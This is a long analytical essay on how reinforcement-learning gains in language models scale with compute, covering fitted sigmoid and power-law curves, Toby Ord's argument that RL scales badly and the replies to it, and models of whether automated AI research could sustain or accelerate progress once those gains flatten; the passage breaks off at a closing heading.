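The researchers started with a model of 8 billion weights that had already been trained on worked examples of reasoning. They took about 53,000 mathematics problems, set 1,000 aside and ran RL on the rest. After every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each held-out problem, and the researchers recorded the share it got right. The set of training problems was fixed, so extra compute meant more passes over the same problems.

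The scores followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*C* is the RL compute spent so far, and *R*(*C*) is the score at that point. *R*<sub>0</sub> is the score before RL. *A* is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never passes as compute grows. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the score has risen halfway from *R*<sub>0</sub> to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

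Suppose *B* is 1 and a model starts at a score of 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.60. At *C*<sub>mid</sub> it scores 0.45. Ten times as much compute raises the score to 0.573, and a hundred times as much raises it to 0.597. The first tenfold increase past the midpoint adds 12 percentage points, the next adds about 2, and all further compute adds less than half a point. If *B* were 2, the model would reach 0.597 at ten times *C*<sub>mid</sub>.

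Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first half of a run and comparing its prediction with the second half. In their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the first half implied a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half stayed close to the prediction. The fitted values imply that the model had made about 93 percent of its possible gain by the halfway mark and 98 percent by the end, so a run ten times as long could have added only the remaining 2 percent.

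### What raises the ceiling and what only speeds the approach

Khatri and colleagues first changed one design choice at a time in a baseline method, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Two changes raised the ceiling a lot. One was a different loss function, the formula that turns the scores of attempts into changes to the weights. The other was more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generate attempts calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text than the chips that update the weights. RL is very sensitive to this mismatch, which more precise arithmetic reduces. Other choices, such as how to normalise the scores, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

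The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceiling hardly changed. Even without the new loss function or the precise arithmetic, it stayed within 0.02 of the full recipe's, about the margin of error the researchers estimated from three identical runs. Undoing a choice mainly made training less efficient. Several of the choices probably fix the same instability, so any one of them can help an unstable method a lot but adds little when the others are already in place.

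Three other changes did raise the ceiling of the sound recipe:

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling (*A*) | GPU-hours to half the gain (*C*<sub>mid</sub>) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion weights | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer responses and larger batches each gained 3.5 points but took more than four times as much compute to get halfway to their final performance, so both would have looked worse in a short comparison. The larger model did much better, surpassing the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. That figure excludes the compute used to pretrain it.

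### Why short runs cannot reveal the ceiling

Several papers from 2026 describe RL gains without any ceiling below a perfect score. The simplest alternative to the sigmoid is a log-linear law:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b \,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

*R*<sub>ref</sub> is the score at some reference amount of compute, *C*<sub>ref</sub>, and *b* is the constant gain from each tenfold increase in compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses this law because most of its RL runs stopped long before their scores levelled off. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Meta has reported the same pattern for the training scores of its Muse Spark model.

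Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a slightly different pattern in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and again in Llama 3 models. They tracked the error rate *L*, the share of problems a model gets wrong, and found a power law:

$$\log L = -k \log C + E$$

*E* is a constant that depends on the model, and *k* measures how efficiently it learns. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by 10<sup>−*k*</sup>. With *k* at 0.1, for example, an error rate of 50 percent falls to 40, then 32, then 25, and it keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts.

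The predictions of these laws differ much more beyond the range of the data than within it. The table below extends the invented example by comparing its sigmoid with a straight line through the same midpoint and with another sigmoid whose ceiling is 0.90.

| Compute, as a multiple of *C*<sub>mid</sub> | Sigmoid, ceiling 0.60 | Log-linear | Sigmoid, ceiling 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.400 |
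| 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.573 | 0.623 | 0.655 |
| 100 | 0.597 | 0.795 | 0.821 |

Between half and twice *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the three curves never differ by more than about 0.006, a gap that noise in a training run could easily hide. Someone who stopped at twice *C*<sub>mid</sub> could therefore fit any of the three to the data, even though the curves differ by more than 0.2 at a hundred times *C*<sub>mid</sub>.

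Even for a long run, the estimated ceiling can depend on which curve is fitted. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. When they left out more of the early data, the prediction fell to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, which is a good reason to prefer it for that run. Its estimate was stable because the data extended to more than four times *C*<sub>mid</sub>, where the curve was visibly bending. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, only the runs with a 20-million-weight model contained enough information to estimate a ceiling.

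Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid and the log-linear law. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Up to step 200 the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, one copy of the model, trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, stayed closer to the log-linear fit. A second copy, whose training set also included 5,000 coding problems, levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Nothing in the first 200 steps had indicated which would happen. If a fairly small change in the training problems can change which curve fits, a company can't safely assume either one for its next run.

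### How much the pretrained model matters

RL starts from the model that pretraining produced, and the effects of the two are hard to separate in ordinary language models because each pretraining run is so expensive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* avoids this problem by using chess. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they ran RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move of the solution right.

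Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. With more RL, the ranking of models by pretraining loss, from lowest to highest, matched their ranking by score more closely, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A smaller test in mathematics gave the same result. It used 14 snapshots of one model, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and the later snapshots scored higher after RL and improved faster.

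Making the model bigger has a more limited effect. Tan and colleagues found that learning efficiency rises with the number of weights *N* but levels off:

$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

*K*<sub>max</sub> is the highest efficiency that a model of any size can reach, and *N*<sub>0</sub> is the size at which a model reaches half that efficiency. In the Qwen models, efficiency improved noticeably more slowly with size above 32 billion weights. For a while, the 32-billion-weight model beat the 72-billion-weight one at equal compute, because a smaller model gets through more training steps. This fits the chess results, in which the amount of pretraining data affected the speed of RL gains more than model size did.

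Pretraining matters so much partly because RL can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Researchers study this by comparing a model's success rate on a single attempt with the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. In the chess experiments, RL steadily improved the single-attempt success rate but barely changed how many puzzles the models solved within 16 attempts, except for the smallest models. Cheng and colleagues often found that a model trained with RL did better than its base model on the first attempt but worse when both had 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. The trained model had concentrated on approaches that usually work and stopped using some that work only occasionally.

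RL can do more than refine what a model already does well. On a task called BoxNet, which the base model almost never solved, RL raised the success rate on single attempts from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. On the hardest chess puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had previously rated below 5 percent, but it also strengthened the model's preference for some wrong moves. For a company, getting a model to use a strategy it almost never used before may be nearly as valuable as teaching it a new one. However, RL has fewer such strategies to find in a weak base model.

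### Ord's case that RL scales badly

Ord measures the returns to RL at the frontier, using charts that OpenAI published for its own models. On the AIME mathematics competition, o1's score rose from about 20 to 80 percent when it used 100 times as much compute to think about each question. A 100-fold increase in RL training compute raised its score only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take a 10,000-fold increase. In a later chart that includes o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute similarly raised the score from about 26 to 88 percent.

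By this measure, ten times as much RL improves performance only about as much as three times as much thinking. Ord checks this against another OpenAI chart, where o3, trained with about ten times as much RL as o1, reaches the same score with about a third as many tokens.

Ord also argues that most of the gain from RL comes from letting models think for longer. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, which was probably its base model. At equal length, the reasoning model's answers were only somewhat better. But RL had taught it to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, which added much more. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost perhaps 1 percent more to train than their base models, but a chain of thought 30 times as long makes every answer 30 times as expensive.

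Ord estimates that a gain similar to the step from one GPT model to the next would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in compute if it came from RL alone. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, and two earlier studies suggest that a 100-fold increase in training is worth about 1,000 times as much thinking. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, so it would need six instead of three. To scale up that far from Grok 4, xAI would need a million data centres as large as its current one, which has 200,000 chips. Ord concludes that RL can't be scaled up much further without adding substantially to total training compute, because RL compute is approaching the size of pretraining compute.

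Ord's million-fold figure is much less certain than the slope it is based on. One of the two earlier studies was about board games, and Ord doubles the number of tenfold increases, which squares any error in the conversion. If 100 times more pretraining were worth only 300 times more thinking, the required increase in RL would be 90,000-fold, which is still out of reach but less than a tenth of Ord's figure.

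### Replies to Ord

Ord also posted the essay on a forum, as *How well does RL scale*, where one commenter objected that RL and longer thinking aren't interchangeable. The commenter argued that extra thinking eventually stops helping, and that RL raises the level at which that happens. If the two were interchangeable, the commenter said, xAI could have matched Grok 4's performance by letting the pre-RL version think 100 times as long. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking useful, but replied that companies then have to pay for that thinking every time someone uses the model.

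The same commenter expected the next three tenfold increases in RL to help at least as much as the last three, because they would make even longer thinking useful. Neither side had data on those future increases. Ord's charts end with models from 2025, and a straight line over four tenfold increases could be followed by three that are equally good or much worse.

They also disagreed about how much people would pay. The commenter expected AI to remain cheaper than hiring a person, and thought people would pay much more for a model that could do longer and harder tasks. Ord answered that a $20 monthly subscription comes to less than a dollar a day, and few people would pay $1,000 a day for a model that thinks 1,000 times as long. He accepted, with some doubt, that a few industrial uses, perhaps including coding, might support much higher prices. AI research is probably one of these uses. A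 company that uses a model for its own experiments doesn't need millions of customers who can afford it, so the cost of long thinking is less of an obstacle to automating research than to selling chatbots.

Ord had linked RL's poor scaling to how little information it provides. A long attempt may earn only a single right-or-wrong mark, so RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. A commenter noted that a constant disadvantage, however large, only shifts the scaling curve sideways. The disadvantage has to grow during training to make each tenfold increase in compute worth less.

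Ord accepted this and suggested how it might grow. The length of R1-Zero's responses grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps so far. If the cost of each step grows that way, total compute *C* grows with the square of the number of steps *n*, so

$$n \propto \sqrt{C}, \qquad \log n = \tfrac{1}{2}\log C + \text{constant}$$

If response length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, a hundred times more compute yields only ten times more steps. If capability also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute as it would if response length stayed constant. The commenter thought this effect was real but guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, rather than the 3 times Ord estimated. Companies could reduce the problem by controlling response length, and they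 have more reason to do so now that RL is expensive.

Ord also conceded that his sentence saying we may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence was stronger than he intended. The forum version allowed for one more tenfold increase in RL before cheap scaling ended. The later preprint allows for one or two.

The experiments on smaller models weaken Ord's case in a different way. OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 reportedly share a base model, so Ord's slope may describe RL on that model rather than RL in general. In the chess and mathematics experiments, models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so a new base model could make the slope steeper. However, o3 probably benefited from better methods and training problems as well as more compute. Ord's charts show the whole improvement as a result of compute, so the return to compute alone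 may have been even lower than Ord estimates.

### From fixed problems to frontier training

Khatri and colleagues' longest run would take half an hour on a cluster with as many chips as xAI used for Grok 4. Small pretraining runs have long been useful for predicting large ones, so the difference in scale doesn't by itself make the results uninformative. A more serious limitation is that the experiments hold the base model, the method and the problems fixed, while companies keep changing all three.

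The effect of those changes may already be visible in the published curves. In Khatri and colleagues' longest run, the model went from 10 to 90 percent of its total gain as compute grew about 13-fold. OpenAI's AIME scores were still rising steadily after RL compute grew 10,000-fold. The two aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's chart starts from far less compute and uses a different test. But a series of S-curves, each with a better method or harder problems than the last, could combine to look like the straight line on OpenAI's chart. The line would then continue only as long as OpenAI kept finding such improvements.

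The experiments are therefore strong evidence that RL stops producing gains when the setup is fixed, but much weaker evidence that this is about to happen at the leading companies. A company whose scores level off can add harder problems, allow longer responses or start from a better base model. Each of these changes takes money or research. The returns to RL compute at the frontier depend on how quickly people, or AI systems, can make these changes.

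Tan and colleagues' results suggest that new problems, one of these inputs, may be less urgent than they look. They kept the total amount of training the same but repeated smaller sets of problems more often. Repeating a set up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training problems too closely and does worse on new ones. Repetition can't replace harder problems, though. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently dropped any problem the model solved at least 90 percent of the time.

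None of these studies tested AI research tasks, so it is unclear how far their results apply to AI research. Nearly all the training problems were mathematics, short coding exercises or chess puzzles. Cheng and colleagues' curves predicted later mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores much less consistently. In Khatri and colleagues' joint run on mathematics and code, going from 10 to 90 percent of the gain took about 9 times as much compute for mathematics and 56 times as much for code. Programming may therefore keep improving over a wider range of compute, but improve less with each increase.

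An agent can work on a research task for hours before it receives any reward, and Khatri and colleagues leave the scaling of that kind of training to future work. Ord and the commenter both think that longer attempts lower the return on compute. If they are right, RL will be least efficient on the long tasks that an automated researcher would have to learn.

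## The argument that automation first makes RL limits irrelevant

A company with automated researchers might not mind if reasoning RL stopped producing gains, because it could set them to work on a replacement. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can do all the research that improves AI.
2. This research can find sources of gains other than today's reasoning RL.
3. Better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining improvements get harder to find.
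4. Neither a shortage of compute for experiments nor the time it takes to train new models stops the process.

If all four are true, progress accelerates after automation even if reasoning RL produces no further gains. This doesn't show that automation will come before the gains flatten, and progress could still hit a later limit.

Past progress supports the second premise. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, mostly before reasoning RL existed. But people found those improvements while their supply of chips was growing, so this trend is weaker evidence about AI systems working with a fixed supply.

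The third premise is stronger than the argument needs. Replacing one exhausted method takes a finite amount of research, which automated researchers might finish even if their progress were slowing.

### How the feedback loop works

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if a company built ASARA, AI that can run the whole development cycle, but got no more chips after that. If progress still kept accelerating, they would call it a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here means everything except hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around a model.

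Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, it has learned enough to halve the compute a researcher needs, so the same chips can run two. If the next halving takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second halving takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. Progress then accelerates, even though improvements are still getting harder to find. In this model, progress accelerates only if each halving takes less than twice as much work as the last.

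The returns to research, *r*, measure this. They are the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Eth and Davidson count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. If *S* is the level of software and *E* is all the research effort so far, then

$$S \propto E^{r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \propto S^{1/r}$$

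Each doubling of *S* therefore multiplies *E* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, and the new effort that each doubling requires grows by the same factor. With fixed compute, a doubling of software also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast. If *T*<sub>n</sub> is the time that the *n*th doubling takes,

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, a figure that Eth and Davidson use as an illustration.

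| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 3.3 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 0.6 months | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 0.25 months | 3.3 months |

When *r* is above 1, doubling times shrink so fast that the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is about nine months at an *r* of 1.2. In reality, *r* has to fall towards zero as software approaches the best that the hardware can run. Eth and Davidson think this limit could be far away. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations between birth and productive adulthood. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP uses 1,000 times as many, so software could double about ten times before training was as efficient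 as human learning.

Over a short period, it matters less whether *r* is above or below 1. Ten doublings take about 14 months at an *r* of 0.9, compared with ten months at an *r* of 1. Even at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to a recent year of progress from software and hardware together. Automated researchers could therefore make up for the lost gains from reasoning RL for about a year without an explosion.

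### What the estimates of *r* rest on

No company has yet handed its research over to AI, so all estimates of *r* come from human research. The method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI compared the fall in training compute from 2012 to 2022 with the number of people publishing on the subject. It got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson collected this and several other estimates:

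| Area | Central estimate of *r* | Weakness as a guide to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Covers the cost of training models, not of running them |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Counts savings in training data, not in compute |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Mostly does not use deep learning |
| Logic-puzzle (satisfiability) solvers | 3.5 | Mostly do not use deep learning |
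| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Infers research effort from US computing jobs and degrees |

They adjusted these figures to reach a best guess for AI. They raised the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after pretraining, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities, which efficiency figures miss. This gave a range of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers got more compute every year and automated researchers in this scenario would not. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that ASARA exists, hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

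Any one of these adjustments could move *r* from one side of 1 to the other, and all of them are judgement calls. The narrow data are therefore a serious objection to the third premise. The best reply is that later estimates, some based on different data, also fall near or above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, though it also relies on data from computer vision, the field that includes image recognition. According to Forethought's summary, the paper gives a probability of about 60 percent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten.

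*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) has the newest estimate of *r*. It mainly measures how fast the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls, since that determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The paper also lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models. These estimates are good evidence against an *r* close to zero, but it could still be above or below 1.

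### A test that applies before full automation

Eth and Davidson's model starts when AI can do all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, July 2026) presents a model that also covers companies that still depend on human researchers. In the model's simplest form, more capable AI adds to research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next AI more capable.

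Economists describe each of these links with an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 percent. The strength of the whole loop is the product of its links. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or compute, if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, which is *r* again. The second is how much research effort rises with AI capabilities, and the third is how much capabilities rise with algorithmic efficiency. In Eth and Davidson's scenario, doubling software doubles the research workforce, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition becomes *r* > 1.

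Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the first term is 1. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and get 6.5 for the third term. The loop then sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

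To see how close companies are to 15 percent, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which is about 9 percent per point when spread over 16 points. To reach 15 percent, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

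The estimates behind this conclusion could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. But they also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. An average since early 2025 also hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more as models improve. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

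A company's progress can also speed up when its loop fails this test, because the loop still amplifies any growth in the company's staff and chips. The faster pace that METR estimated at Anthropic therefore does not show that progress would keep accelerating by itself.

### Experiments need compute

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson said the strongest objection to the idea of a software explosion is that experiments require a lot of compute. Automated researchers could produce an enormous number of ideas, but they would have to test many of them by training models, and the chips for that are limited.

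How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose that the two start out equally important and that neither replaces the other easily. One standard formula for research effort in such a case is

$$F = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L}$$

*K* is compute for experiments and *L* is labour, both measured relative to today's amounts, and *F* is 1 today. If labour grows a millionfold while compute stays the same, *F* rises only to 2, and no amount of labour can raise it further. If thinking substitutes easily for experiments, *F* has no such ceiling.

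Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case holds by estimating the elasticity of substitution between staff and research compute. If it is above 1, companies can readily replace one input with the other, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds research back. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

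Their simplest version gave 2.58, so labour could easily substitute for compute. Their second version counted how many experiments a company can afford at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments get more expensive as models grow, even while computing gets cheaper. This version gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

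They had only 27 observations and little direct data on research compute, which they assumed was always a third of training compute. But an estimate by Josh You, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that OpenAI used far more compute on experiments than on final training runs in 2024. An error in the ratio cancels out of the comparison if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. The data therefore do little to settle the question.

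Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. Automated researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and learn more from small models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and companies use every efficiency gain to train a better model of the same size, the number of experiments they can run stays the same.

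In the middle case, where labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in Cotra's model, doubling the workforce multiplies research effort by only about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1/2</sup> times as long as the last, so *r* has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. None of the central estimates for machine learning is that high. But if the compute needed for each experiment falls as fast as software improves, *r* only has to be above 1. The size of the experiments that researchers need may therefore matter more to the third and fourth premises together than a better estimate of *r*.

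A related worry is that some past algorithmic improvements may have worked only because companies kept building larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A company with fixed compute would miss out on improvements that depend on larger models. Researchers may also have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected more chips, and automated researchers without that prospect might look for, and find, different ideas.

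### New models take time to train

Most research ideas, however good, only help once a company trains a model with them, and pretraining takes weeks or months. Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. If automated researchers make training 30 times as efficient, the company can finish a run in a third of the time and still get a model as good as one trained with ten times the compute.

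Suppose that the first run takes *T*<sub>1</sub> and each later run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before. Any number of runs then fits into

$$T_1(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{T_1}{1-k}$$

If the first run takes two months, the runs take eight months in total if each is 25 percent shorter than the last, and 20 months if each is 10 percent shorter. Efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, so progress accelerates more slowly. Davidson estimated that the need for training would make the period from the first ASARA to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long, which would delay strongly superhuman AI but not prevent it.

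In the 2023 talk, Davidson also pointed to improvements that need little training, such as better instructions and tools for a model, and fine-tuning that often used less than 1 percent of the original compute. Fine-tuning is now a weaker example because RL has become one of the largest parts of training at some companies. RL on long tasks is also hard to speed up because the model must finish an attempt before learning from it. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had required an agent to finish a four-hour research task, the run would have taken almost five years. Companies could use fewer, larger steps or overlap them, but extra chips alone would not shorten a four-hour attempt.

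### Automated researchers may themselves depend on RL

The argument's weakest point is how AI becomes good enough to make the first premise true. The systems closest to doing AI research owe much of their skill at programming and running experiments to reasoning RL. If the gains from that training end early, AI may never reach the threshold by this route. The other three premises would then not apply, and the limits of RL would have determined the outcome.

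The argument therefore can't help anyone estimate which date comes first. Eth and Davidson's 30 to 60 percent chance of an explosion applies only once ASARA exists. If ASARA has a 50 percent chance of arriving before the flattening, and the order has no effect on *r*, the chance that automation comes first and an explosion follows is 15 to 30 percent.

More copies of a model can't necessarily make up for missing skill. Tadepalli objects that in the usual growth models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore has two conditions for an explosion. Efficiency has to improve fast enough to keep adding automated researchers, which is the *r* of 1.07. The share of research that only humans can do also has to shrink fast enough. Tadepalli calls the measure of this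 the capability returns:

$$r_C = \frac{k \, s \, g_h}{(1-\sigma)\, g_R}$$

Here *g*<sub>h</sub> is the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate, and *s* is the share of that growth that comes from better software. The parameter *k*, unrelated to the *k* for training runs, describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs humans. Finally, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and *g*<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of research staff.

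The result is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and an explosion needs both measures to be above 1. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both measures were above 1 in 49 percent of draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

The 3.45 figure assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, its pace since 2023, and reasoning RL arrived during that period. If the flattening of RL cut software's contribution to horizon growth by about 70 percent, capability returns would fall to 1. At the slower average pace of 2019 to 2025, one doubling every 196 days, they would still be about 2.3. On these numbers, the loop would continue if growth returned to the longer trend, but not if it stalled almost completely.

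Progress could also continue only on the kinds of work that RL teaches well. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad ones that other valuable work requires. They expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than others, so progress could accelerate for a while and then stall on the parts that AI can't improve. METR saw something like this on a small scale when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about later models. Still, the agents levelled off on a task that RL should prepare them for better than most research,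 because faster training is easy to check.

An early plateau in RL gains might only delay automation, because AI can also improve through larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. If software stopped contributing and compute kept growing as before, the horizon would still double about every eight months. If full automation needs a horizon 16 times as long as today's, the four doublings would take about 32 months with compute alone, compared with about 17 at the recent pace. The delay would be longer if part of the growth Tadepalli credits to compute came from the one-time expansion of RL, or if longer horizons on checkable tasks don't bring the judgement that research needs.

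## What partial automation can do after RL gains flatten

Suppose the gains from reasoning RL flatten at a company where AI writes the code and runs many of the experiments, while people still choose the questions and judge the results. The company can't leave the search for a new source of gains to its AI systems, but its researchers get much more done than they used to. Whether that makes up for the lost gains depends on how much of the company's progress came from RL and how much progress the extra research adds.

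### The price of replacing RL

In an invented example, a company's models improve by 1.0 units a year: 0.5 from scaling up RL, 0.3 from all other research and 0.2 from growth in compute. Then RL flattens and contributes only 0.1. If nothing else changes, the pace drops to 0.6. To keep it at 1.0, other research has to supply 0.7, which is 2.3 times as much as before. If research output grows with the square root of effort, as in Cotra's model with fixed compute for experiments, the effort has to grow by a factor of

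$$\left(\frac{1.0 - 0.2 - 0.1}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 5.4$$

| What RL still contributes | What other research must supply | Effort needed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 7.1 times |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 times |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.0 times |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 times |

Small remaining gains from RL therefore matter a lot, and AI may help to preserve them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes an optimistic scenario in which AI systems that have automated their own research generate the data and learning environments for the next generation. Systems that have only partly automated research could generate some of these too.

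The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 would not quite be enough. It would double the output of other research to 0.6, for a total of 0.9. Cotra's rough figure of a tenfold research speedup would give a total of about 1.25. But both totals assume that the company's other research yielded 0.3 before AI helped with it. If AI was already helping, the 0.3 includes the speedup, and the company needs a further 5.4-fold gain.

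By Amdahl's law, people can do at most 18 percent of the original work if research is to go 5.4 times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. If AI does its part 10 times faster than people did, people can do only about 9 percent.

Compute could also limit progress. Under the stricter formula, in which labour can't easily replace experiments, even unlimited labour would only double research output. The company needs to multiply its output by 2.3 to maintain the pace, so no amount of AI help would be enough. Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle which formula is right.

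If RL gains flatten because good tasks run short or returns fall, the company can give experiments the chips it had meant for larger RL runs. With twice the experiment compute, it would need only about 2.7 times the labour under the square-root rule and 2.8 times under the stricter formula. If gains flatten only because RL already uses a large share of all compute, the company has fewer chips to spare because those in RL are still doing useful work.

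### Why a single speedup fades

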